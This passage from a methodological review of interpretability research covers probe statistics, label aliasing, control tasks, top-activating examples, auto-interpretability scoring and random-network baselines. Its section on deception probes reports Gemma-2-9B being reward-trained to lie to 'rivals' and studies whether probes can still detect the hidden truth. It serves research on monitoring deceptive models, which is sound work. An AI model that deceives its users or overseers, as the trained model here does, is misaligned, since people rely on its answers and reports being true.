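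The other remedy is to include the search in the null model. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) says that the entire analysis must be repeated on the shuffled data, so a researcher who reports a maximum over layers must also take the maximum over layers in each shuffled run. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) does this for the best of 64 positions in a model. With 200 shuffled runs, the smallest p-value it can obtain is 1/201, or about 0.005, and it warns readers to treat 0.005 as that minimum and not as an estimate.

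### Labels that cannot tell two properties apart

A researcher can train a probe correctly and still not know what it measures. Suppose she trains a truth probe on a model that always answers truthfully. The true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are then the same on every training example, so she cannot tell from the labels which of the two the probe has learned to detect.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then says he is an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the prompt also sets a code for the answer, such as K for 1 and L for 0. The letters change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by reading which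 letter the model is about to produce.

| Trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are identical, so fitting a probe to either set is the same calculation and produces the same direction. On rival trials, the two sets of labels are opposites. Flipping every label swaps the positive and negative cases, which changes an AUROC of p to 1 − p, so a probe's AUROC as a truth detector and its AUROC as a prescribed-answer detector must sum to one.

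Jayabahu checked this sum at 751 combinations of experiment and layer, and the largest deviation was about 2 parts in 10¹⁶. As Jayabahu says, this check tests only the code. Because of the sum, a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.01 is also a prescribed-answer detector with an AUROC of 0.99, so its low score alone doesn't show that a deceptive model has hidden or lost the truth.

The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. After training, the model lied on every rival trial tested. A probe fitted on ally trials at the final layer had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on held-out rival trials, averaged over three training runs. Jayabahu also fitted a probe on ally and rival trials together, where the two labels disagree on half the examples. This probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs, so the activations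 still encoded the truth in a form a linear probe could read.

The labels guarantee the sum, but the 0.006 is an empirical result. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Even in the models that lied reliably, ally-fitted probes tracked the truth at some earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. In one of the Gemma runs, the AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0.000 from layer 29 to the end. Which property an ambiguous probe follows is therefore an empirical question that can't be settled from the ally trials.

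Jayabahu cautions that the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples (700 against about 350), including labelled examples of deception, and that the experiment didn't compare the probes using equal numbers. The experiment therefore shows that the bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Anyone monitoring a model they haven't yet caught lying may also have no labelled lies to train on.

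The more serious caveat is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy retained from the prompt. Jayabahu also tested a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe then stayed at chance up to layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but the model in this version was following an instruction to deceive and lied on only 54.5% of rival trials. Three attempts to train a model to lie reliably on this version, using rewards, failed.

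We also don't learn whether the model uses the information the probe reads. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

The same ambiguity arises with ordinary sentences. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* fitted a truth direction on affirmative statements only. That direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while a direction fitted on both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The labels on affirmative statements fit both "this sentence is true" and "these two things belong together", but "Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France belong together.

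### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare conditions by fitting a new probe in each, so a difference in AUROC may come from the model or from the probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. A single probe, fitted under a reference wording and then frozen, had AUROCs for truth on rival trials between 0.875 and 1.000 across the 14 wordings. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival trials. The frozen probe's scores suggest that the low AUROCs came from refitting the probe rather than from the model inverting its representation of truth.

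In the most extreme case, the refitted and frozen probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Testing on held-out ally trials couldn't have revealed this difference, because those trials had the same ambiguity as the training data.

A frozen probe tests whether one direction keeps its meaning across conditions, while a refitted probe tests whether some direction can be found in each condition, so freezing a probe isn't always better. Jayabahu took probes from a game where a bit is stated and applied them to a version where the model has to infer it. The frozen probes scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both results would let readers see whether the original direction has changed its meaning or no direction can be found at all.

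### What deception probes learn from instructions

Many deception probes have labels of this ambiguous kind. Natarajan and colleagues use a design from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They prompt the model to pretend to be an honest person in one case and a deceptive person in the other. After each prompt, they insert the same factual statement as the model's answer instead of letting the model write one. They then cut off the statement's last five tokens and train a probe to identify which prompt preceded it. The label therefore records which kind of person the model was told to pretend to be.

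When a model does write its own answers, it is possible to calculate how often "the model was told to lie" agrees with "the model lied". Let d_h be the share of lies under the honest instruction and d_d the share under the deceptive one, on questions where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. With equal numbers of both, Jayabahu shows that the agreement is

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d].

If a model always obeys, the label for what it was told to do and the label for whether it lied are perfectly aliased, with an agreement rate of 1. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials. A researcher can find out which label the probe follows only from the other 21.5%, and she needs enough of these trials. If the labels agree 99% of the time, finding 25 disagreements takes about 2,500 trials.

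With inserted answers, the same share f of statements is false under both instructions, so the agreement is ½[(1 − f) + f] = ½ for any f, and the label carries no information about whether the statement is false. In Jayabahu's own version of this set-up, the inserted answers gave no value for the bit, so the data contained no lies. Probes still distinguished the two instructions with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when the test used new episodes and new wordings.

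Natarajan and colleagues accept that the label isn't about content and argue that their probes detect an intent to deceive. As evidence, they report that the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC across 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. These figures show that the prompts largely determine what the probe does, but they could also result if the probe detected only the style of the instruction. The transfer results are better evidence. Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 for the original probe on scenarios such as concealed insider trading, which look nothing like the training data. Jayabahu also found that probes at two middle layers detected instructions in a wording they hadn't been trained on, with AUROCs of at least 0.974.

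A probe that detects an instruction to deceive does not necessarily detect lying. Jayabahu tested whether, among trials where the model had been told to deceive, the probe's score separated those where it lied from those where it didn't. Only two of the five instruction wordings produced enough disobedient trials for the test. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so whether lying trials scored higher or lower depended on the wording. Natarajan and colleagues found that their standard probe often flagged fiction, and that it flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson.

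von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier truth and deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther. In this first test the system prompt (the instructions that precede the conversation) gives away the label, since every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers then placed the true and the false answers after the same character prompt. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and one that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. One trained on true and false answers to identical prompts hardly moved (0.906 to 0.901).

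The falls reflect more than the leaked label, because after a flat-earther prompt the true answer is also less likely and disobeys the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues built separate tests for these factors, including one for obedience. In that test, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers are a correct one in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Truth and obedience are exact opposites here, so the AUROCs for the two sum to one, as in Jayabahu's game. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 for truth, and therefore between 0.61 and 0.97 for obedience, which most of them detected very well. The exception, which had ranked answers backwards in the first test, scored 0.956 for truth.

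Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe, adding questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.000 on the obedience test, which they say is expected because the added examples separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is stronger evidence because they were not in its training data. They expect that other confounds remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on each of their separate tests, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

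### Control tasks, shuffled labels and text-only baselines

Probing research has standard controls, each of which guards against a particular fault. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were concerned that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Their main example was labelling words by part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

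A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was only 4.5 points. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the control. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

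*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too different from language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorization is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether performance on random labels reflects only the probe's ability. Its method scored 74.48% on such a task, which would make it the least selective method in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. If the network's activations preserve each word's identity, they already contain most of what the control task requires.

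Control tasks can't detect aliasing. If two properties give every example the same label, a probe has the same accuracy and control accuracy for both, and therefore the same selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the target property. This conclusion is too strong, because the activations may encode a different property that gives the same labels.

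Shuffling the labels is a simpler check. It breaks the link between the labels and everything else, so it can show how high a probe scores through overfitting or a search over layers. It doesn't identify what a probe relies on when it scores higher with the real labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognize which of ten emotions a description expressed. Chance was 10.0%, shuffled labels gave 10.6%, and the best probe reached 63.6%, an apparent gain of 53 points. But a classifier that saw only the words of the description reached 54.6%, so the model's activations added 9 points.

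Researchers can make a shuffled-label control stricter by shuffling in a way that preserves a suspected shortcut. *Unread or Unenforced?* shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, so that a probe using only length would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run without reasoning, and trained probes to predict which states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. Shuffling labels only among states at the same position preserves that advantage. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by average AUROC margins of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models tested.

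A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but without the model's activations. The usual version counts the words in each text, gives rare words more weight and fits a logistic regression. For a probe of unsafe prompts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried baselines that used single words, pairs of words, short strings of characters or text length, and kept the strongest. Selecting the best of four baselines biases the comparison against the researchers' own claim.

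Some probes clearly outperform classifiers based on word counts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for a sentiment probe, against 0.83 from word counts, which can't handle phrases like "not bad". In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on the same artificial conversations as the probe did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets.

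*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model if and only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the more common label. This rule is useful but too simple. A model computes its activations from the text, so a better text classifier might close the gap. The baseline's score also depends on the amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a classifier using word counts detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.836 after training on 500 labelled examples and 0.904 after about 5,000. A probe that only matches the baseline may still be detecting something the model represents, if it can also be predicted from the words.

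The baseline's score also depends on which text it is given. For a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, a baseline classifier that is given the instruction can score perfectly from the single word "deceptive". A classifier given only the inserted answer must score at chance, since the answers are identical, so beating it would only show that the probe scores above chance.

Another model can serve as a baseline in place of word counts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe to predict which prompts would derail the answers of a model with 70 billion parameters. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onward the probe beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. But a probe on a model with one billion parameters, which had never produced any of those answers, reached 0.72. Much of what the first probe read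 was therefore probably the ambiguity of the prompts. The remaining 14 points may say something about the large model, or only that it reads the same prompts in more detail. (Running the probe on a network with random weights is a related check.)

Subtracting an estimated baseline from a probe's result adds the estimate's error to that result. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to look for benchmark contamination by testing whether a model's activations separate questions it may have seen in training from questions it hasn't. The two sets often differ in topic or date, so Braun subtracted an estimate of how well such surface differences would separate them at each layer. When Braun repeated the estimate with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution for one test. Including that variation raised the test's p-value from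 0.0075 to 0.0745.

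## Choosing examples by how strongly they activate a unit

Interpretability researchers often start with a unit of a network, which may be a neuron, a direction or a latent (one unit of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary), and try to find out what it responds to. This avoids the ambiguous labels that can arise when training a probe to find a labelled concept in the activations. Nobody can read every text the network has processed, so researchers usually read the ones that activate the unit most.

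### Two ways to find a strong input

Activation maximization means finding an input x that makes a unit's activation a(x) as large as possible. The simpler way is to run the network on every text or image in a dataset D, rank them by activation and keep the top 10 or 20. Some input always ranks first, so every unit has a top example x* that satisfies a(x*) ≥ a(x) for every x in D.

The other way is to synthesise an input. With an image network, researchers start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

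x ← x + ε∇a(x).

They repeat this many times, usually with extra constraints that keep the picture smooth, and call the result a feature visualization. The search may stop short of the highest possible value, but *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) observed that it usually reaches activations far above those that natural images produce.

Text consists of separate tokens, so researchers can't adjust it gradually in the same way. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write the text instead. They gave it a direction v and rewarded it according to how closely the activations on its text aligned with v at the best-matching token. For 512 latents unseen in training, the best of eight passages activated the latent 89% of the time, and 31%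 of the time it did so more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

Both methods therefore find an input that activates the unit strongly compared with the alternatives. This is true by construction, or nearly so, and does not show how the unit responds to the other inputs.

### A million tokens

Suppose a researcher studies one unit over a million tokens. Concept A occurs at 1,000 of them, where the unit's activation follows a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, written N(4,1). At the other 999,000 tokens, the activation follows N(0,1). She then reads the 20 tokens with the highest activations.

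The 20th-highest activation among the A tokens is about 6.05. An ordinary token has about a 7 in 10 billion chance of exceeding this, so the expected number of ordinary tokens above it is 0.0007. The top 20 examples therefore almost surely all have A, and she might report that the unit detects A.

But if she counts any activation above 2 as a detection, most of the detections are something else:

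| Activation above | Tokens with A | Other tokens | Share with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 977 | 22,727 | 4% |
| 3 | 841 | 1,349 | 38% |
| 4 | 500 | 32 | 94% |
| 5 | 159 | 0.3 | 99.8% |

Tokens without A rarely activate the unit above 2, but there are 999 times as many of them as tokens with A. The top 20 examples correctly suggest that A produces the strongest activations, but they contain no information about activations between 2 and 3, where nearly all the tokens lack A.

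A unit would have top examples even if its activations were unrelated to the content of the text. The largest of a million independent draws from N(0,1) averages about 4.9, and the 20th largest is about 4.1. If a researcher searches a million texts and reports that the best one activates a unit at almost five standard deviations above its mean, the right baseline is 4.9, not zero. Real activations often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the right baseline may be even higher.

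### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave an early warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They found that a single neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. The same was true of linear combinations of activations, so studying directions instead of neurons does not avoid the problem.

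Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representation space and partly to the datasets, since common text datasets cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to several kinds of sentence but a collection of news reports contains only one of them, the neuron's top examples from that collection will all be of that kind. Another collection could suggest a different concept.

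Comparing top examples from several datasets would help with a neuron like that, but not with the unit in the worked example, because A would come first in every dataset that contained enough of it.

### Visualizations that mislead

Synthetic images raise a further problem because the network may process them differently from natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues first showed that a unit's responses to the two kinds of image can be completely unrelated. They replaced units in the last layer of an image classifier, Inception-V1, with small circuits, each containing a detector that distinguishes natural images from the synthetic ones that appear during visualization. Given a natural image, the circuit copies the original unit, which might respond to feathers, but given a synthetic image it copies a different unit, so the visualization might show a donut. The detector was right 99.49% of the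 time, and replacing every unit in the layer reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method, which needs no detector, adds units that are inactive on natural images and become active only at the much higher activations that optimization reaches. Geirhos and colleagues used it to make the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer of another network look almost identical, without changing the network's accuracy.

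These networks had been deliberately altered, so the researchers also checked an ordinary Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's visualization with those produced by natural images of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two natural images of the same class score 1 and images of different classes score 0. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for a visualization of a cat were about as unlike those for cat photographs as the activations for aeroplane photographs were.

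Similarity rose in the last third of the network, but the optimization had targeted units in the last layer, so some rise there was to be expected. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment supports this for the method and last-layer units they tested. They propose the comparison as a check that other methods should have to pass.

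Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the problem isn't specific to one method. For x between 0 and 1, for example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so perfect visualizations of the two would be identical. But at x = 0.9, f is 0.9 and g is about 0.00003. Their proof shows that for neural networks in general, and even for functions known never to decrease, knowing the location and size of the two extremes cannot guarantee a better prediction at other inputs than guessing the midpoint of the two values. This is a worst-case result. Units in trained networks may be much easier to predict from their extremes than g is, but showing that requires other evidence.

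### An auto-interpretability pipeline, step by step

Sparse autoencoders can have millions of latents, so researchers use language models to read the examples and describe the pattern. An auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can then predict a unit's activity from the description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used pipeline, released as software called delphi. It works as follows:

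1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record when each latent is active.
2. For each latent, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active.
3. Show these to a language model, the explainer, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
4. Choose a second set of excerpts for testing, some in which the latent is active and some in which it isn't.
5. Give another language model, the scorer, the description and the test excerpts, and count how often it correctly identifies the active ones.

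Circularity can enter at steps 2 and 4. If both steps take the strongest activations, the description is tested only on the part of the range that it came from, even if the test tokens are new. Suppose the explainer in the worked example sees the top 20 tokens and writes "concept A". The tokens ranked 21 to 40 almost surely carry A too, and random inactive tokens almost surely don't, so a competent scorer labels nearly all of them correctly. If the positive examples were instead a random sample of all tokens above 2, the scorer would recognise about 4% of them, and its balanced accuracy would be about 0.52, where chance is 0.5.

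Step 5 has several versions. In detection, the scorer judges whether an excerpt as a whole activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, an older method, the scorer predicts the activation at every token, and researchers correlate its predictions with the real values. They have usually run simulation on a "top-and-random" mixture of the strongest excerpts and random ones. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias, and say researchers accept it because simulation takes a lot of compute and the mixture gives steadier scores from few examples.

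Describing a unit from its highest-activating examples is still common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in auto-interpretability scores to pipeline choices. It gives the explainer the 10 highest-activating sentences and uses 10 random inactive sentences as negatives for detection. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes units from at most five top examples, then tests the descriptions on held-out active examples and random negatives. Holding examples out ensures that the explainer's examples aren't reused for scoring, but whether it exposes a narrow description depends on how strongly the held-out examples activate the unit.

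### What these descriptions miss

Paulo and colleagues tested this effect on more than 500 latents. They wrote descriptions from the excerpts that activated each latent most strongly, from random active excerpts, or from excerpts spread across the activation range. They scored each description on 100 inactive excerpts and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution. Descriptions written from the strongest activations were better at excluding inactive excerpts but worse at recognising active ones, especially weak ones, and they scored lower on average. The researchers note that testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden this difference.

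Broader sampling also had a drawback, since descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activations were sometimes too general to be useful.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues give figures for the loss. They described each latent using the 16 excerpts in a corpus that activated it most strongly, then tested the descriptions on other text. They drew the active test excerpts from four equal-width bands of activation, ranging from zero to a high value for that latent. The scorer recognised 71% of the active excerpts overall, but only 37% of those in the weakest band.

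They then replaced the corpus excerpts with 16 synthesised passages for each latent. The scorer now recognised only 38% of the active excerpts, while its accuracy on inactive ones rose from 91% to 99%. One latent, which they picked to illustrate a clear failure, responds to language about scientific discovery. The strongest synthesised passage activated it at 16.98, compared with 15.71 for the strongest corpus excerpt. But the synthesised passages kept repeating phrases about an analysis that identified "numerous known compounds", and the explainer described that template. Balanced accuracy was 0.62 with this description and 0.88 with the description based on corpus excerpts.

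The researchers suspect that the synthesised passages were too alike. Choosing the 16 most varied of 64 passages, instead of the 16 with the strongest activations, raised average balanced accuracy only from 0.68 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for corpus excerpts. They also note that the test favours descriptions written from corpus excerpts by construction, because the test excerpts also come from a corpus.

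A training method can build in the same preference for narrow descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained an explainer by scoring candidate descriptions. Another language model wrote several texts to fit each description, and the description's score was the highest activation among those texts. Suppose a latent reaches 10 on the programming language Dart and 4 on other languages. The description "Dart" would score 10. The more complete "programming languages, especially Dart" could score no higher, and would score only 4 if none of its texts mentioned Dart.

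One of their examples does concern Dart. The trained explainer's description named a particular library, file and class, and a text written from it activated the latent at 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6. He and colleagues evaluated the method on new latents, but several of their measures also depend on how strongly generated texts activate the latent, so the training partly selected for better results on those measures. The method also did best in five of six comparisons on a separate measure concerning the latent's effect on the model's output, so the shared use of activation strength is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

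### Clues that replace the description

Selecting excerpts by their peaks can also make the test answerable without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public site that stores latents and their descriptions. The pipeline cut each active excerpt to 17 tokens around its strongest activation, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. The rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions.

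The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on this reconstruction, and it scored 0.969. Chen also found double dipping in the current version of delphi, which draws the explanation and test examples with the same random seed. For every latent, the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 test examples.

A high score on a top-and-random test, which mixes the sequences that activate a unit most strongly with random ones, may show only that the scorer can tell which sequences are active, not which tokens. Let η² be the share of the variance in activation that lies between sequences rather than between tokens in the same sequence. A predictor that gives every token in a sequence the same value can reach a correlation of at most η with the true activations, and mixing the strongest sequences with random ones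 raises this limit by increasing the differences between sequences. In a sample of 400 neurons from a set that OpenAI released in 2023, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions, made from written descriptions, had an average correlation of 0.160.

The scorers may not have used the clues. The ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer in only 16 cases for each scorer, and the scorers rarely made the same mistake. Chen also used a different scorer to score 49 latents on natural text cut at random positions. The ranking was similar to the one from the original excerpts (rank correlation 0.73), and the preregistered test did not show that the clue had reordered the latents.

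On the natural text, that scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the correct descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so the descriptions did contain information about the latents. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description.

### A pipeline with the repairs

Delisle and Tan (2026) combine several remedies in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In many language models, a single direction accounts for most of the variance in activations. To test whether removing this direction during training makes an autoencoder's most important latents easier to describe, they trained some autoencoders normally and others with the direction removed. They then compared the 100 most important latents of each, with 100 random latents as controls.

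The descriptions were written from one set of articles and tested on another, each about 500,000 tokens. The model writing a description was given up to ten of the excerpts that activated the latent most strongly and five from each quarter of its nonzero activations. The model testing the description was given up to 50 active excerpts, spread across the same quarters, and 50 random inactive ones. In a harder test, the inactive excerpts were ones where a latent with a similar direction was active. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrote descriptions and tested the other's.

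With Qwen as explainer, the average AUROC across eight models for the random latents of the normal autoencoders fell from 0.79 with random negatives to 0.68 with hard ones. A description such as "medical terms" is enough to tell a medical excerpt from a random one, but it can't separate a latent for drug doses from a neighbouring one for diagnoses.

Swapping the models also changed the results. In GPT-2, removing the dominant direction raised the AUROC of the important latents by 0.257 when Qwen wrote the descriptions, but by only 0.049 when Mistral did. With hard negatives, it raised AUROC by 0.222 with Qwen as explainer and lowered it by 0.010 with Mistral. With random negatives, AUROC rose under both arrangements in each of the five models where the dominant direction had caused the most trouble, so the presence of a gain is fairly robust. A study that used only Qwen as explainer would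 have missed how much the size of the gain varies.

Sampling "across the range" can mean drawing from groups with equal numbers of examples or from activation bands of equal width. *DECODE* (2026) does the first, dividing active examples by activation strength into four equal groups and taking five from each. If the researcher in the worked example did this for all tokens above 2, fewer than one of her 20 examples would carry A on average, because A makes up only 4% of those tokens. If she instead took five from each of four equally wide bands between 2 and the highest activation, about 7.2, about 13 of the 20 would carry A.

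The first sample reflects how often the unit is active at each level, but the explainer could easily miss A. The second makes A visible but greatly overstates how common it is. For testing, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report a separate result for each band, which is more useful than either average because it shows the activation strength at which the description stops working.

### What top examples do support

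The best argument for using top examples is that they reveal rare cases. In the worked example, a random sample of 20 tokens with activations above 2 has a 43% chance of containing no A. Reading the top 20 would reveal A, and the researcher could then test it on a broader sample. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

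A top example is also direct evidence for the modest claim that a particular input activates a unit to a particular degree. Anyone with the model can check this by running the input through it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues see this as an advantage over written descriptions, which a person or another model has to judge.

Their synthesised passages also did well on a test whose answers didn't depend on activation strength. The researchers built directions for 334 known concepts, each from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without. A judge model read eight passages for a direction and chose among ten concepts. It picked the right one 95.8% of the time with synthesised passages and 61.4% of the time with the strongest corpus excerpts. When it read passages written for a different direction, it never picked the original concept. Strong examples can therefore identify what a direction stands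 for, even though the same kind of passage gave poor descriptions of when latents are active.

Top examples can support a claim about strong activations if the researcher states the threshold and checks fresh examples above it. In the worked example, "activations above 4 usually mean A" is true, since 94% of those tokens carry A. An alarm for A set at 4 would give few false alarms but miss half of the A tokens. The researcher can't learn how many it misses from the top 20 examples, and needs a sample of A tokens chosen regardless of how strongly they activate the unit.

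## Methods that also explain random networks

Choosing top examples limits which inputs a researcher sees, and the range of explanations she accepts can also settle a result in advance. A polynomial of degree at most 9 can pass exactly through any 10 points with different x-values, so a perfect fit to 10 points is no evidence that a polynomial law produced them. Similarly, if a family of explanations contains a good fit for every network, she learns little about the network she is studying by finding one.

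Researchers can check whether an interpretability method's score depends on training by running the same method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method scores about as well on the random network, its score on the trained network is not evidence that training produced what the explanation describes.

### Probes on a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem with a copy of BERT that has random weights. The model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, and its activations at each layer were averaged over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with the sentiment of the review at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation. The correction for multiple comparisons was deliberately left out, as in the salmon study. According to the paper,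 the correction would probably remove the correlations.

The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the activations do contain information about whether a review is good, though that information comes from the text rather than from training. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a sentence's average activation depends on its words, and a probe can learn which words go with good reviews.

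The paper therefore proposes a test of what training adds. Researchers apply the whole method to the real network and to B random ones, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one)/(B + 1).

In a larger sentiment experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but at no layer did their accuracy differ significantly from that of probes on 100 random copies. BERT's advantage over the random copies did tend to grow in later layers, and the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the identity of each word.

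A third experiment shows that a trained network can pass the test. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The random copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network) and had random weights everywhere else. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly from 45%. By the end of the network, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. Because they all had the same embeddings, this difference measures what the later layers learned. Randomizing the embeddings as well would have tested the whole network.

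### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on five versions of them:

| Version | Weights | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Text |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | Text |
| Randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Text |
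| Randomized except embeddings | As above, but with the trained embeddings | Text |
| Control | Trained | Fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding |

A language model described 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, and the descriptions were scored by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the AUROCs for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The scores separated trained from randomized networks better in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had also found a clear difference.

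The control was bound to score near chance, because its activations contained no information about the text that the descriptions referred to. It shows that the scoring procedure can give a low score, but unlike the randomized versions, it does not test whether a score depends on training.

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that a random network may preserve real structure in its input. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

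Wx = (WD)z.

In a random network, the features have different directions, but the same few are active. Researchers could therefore use an autoencoder to find a latent for the word "dog" and describe it correctly, but they would be wrong to attribute it to something the network had learned.

Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They also ran small simulations in which random networks seemed to make their input sparser, even when the input was Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect explains their results.

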